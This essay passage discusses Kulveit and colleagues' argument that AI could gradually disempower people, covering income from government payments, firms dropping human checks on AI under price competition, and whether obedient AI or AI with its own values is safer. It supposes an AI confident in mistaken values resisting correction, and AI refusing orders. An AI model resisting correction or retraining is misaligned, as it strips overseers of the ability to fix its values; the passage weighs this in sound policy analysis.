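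Government payments could replace lost wages but leave people with less power over the government. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every adult $30,000 a year. People who have lost their jobs can still pay the rent, but their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it later cut the payment to $15,000, they couldn't threaten to stop working. They could still vote, but they would have less to bargain with if officials ignored the result.

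Kulveit and colleagues think people might become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Critics reply that the owners of obedient AI would notice the problem and correct it. Suppose AI systems report honestly on what they are doing, people rather than AI systems own the companies, and countries avoid a world war. Shareholders could then stop their companies from harming them, and a politician could win an election by promising that data centers would no longer take the voters' electricity. On this view, a small group might gain far too much power, but it is hard to see how everyone would lose power.

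Owners may notice a problem and still be unable to solve it alone. Suppose every freight company pays people to check its AI's decisions. The checks cost 2 percent of revenue, and profit is 3 percent of revenue. One company drops the checks and cuts its prices by 2 percent. If the others match its prices and keep their checks, their profit falls to about 1 percent. All of them may see that the industry is getting harder to control, but a company that keeps its checks while others drop them earns less than they do. A law could require every company to keep the checks, if the government still answered to people who wanted such a law.

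Sparta also gives us reason to doubt that people who notice a decline will stop it, since its citizens had more than a century to act. Still, the critics are right that competition alone doesn't explain how shareholders would lose control of companies that obey them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing about people who own little, because they could lose their influence even if all shareholders kept theirs.

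### Obedience or good values

For this reason, some people think AI with good values would be safer than AI that just does what its owner says. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have always depended on soldiers and police who could refuse an order. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Perfectly obedient AI soldiers would have attacked, but ones with good values might also have refused.

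The difficulty is getting the values right. A developer may teach an AI system something subtly different from what it intended, and if the system is confident in its values, it may resist correction. A million copies of one model might also all make the same mistake, whether obeying a bad order or refusing a good one. Human soldiers differ from one another, so some are likely to refuse a bad order, and a mistaken refusal won't disable a whole army. If a single company chose the values, it would be deciding which orders other people's armies and officials could carry out.

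But refusing an order is different from seizing power. The troops in Moscow refused to attack, whereas the Bahris killed the heir and took over the country. Developers could try to build AI that refuses to help with a massacre or a coup but never stops people from shutting it down or retraining it, so that they could still correct its values if those turned out to be bad.

But an owner who can retrain an AI system can also train it to stop refusing. So this approach protects other people only if the owner can't change the system alone. Medieval kings had to bargain with their nobles because the nobles controlled many of the soldiers. A law could create a similar need to bargain by requiring a court and the legislature to approve any change in what a military AI system will refuse to do.
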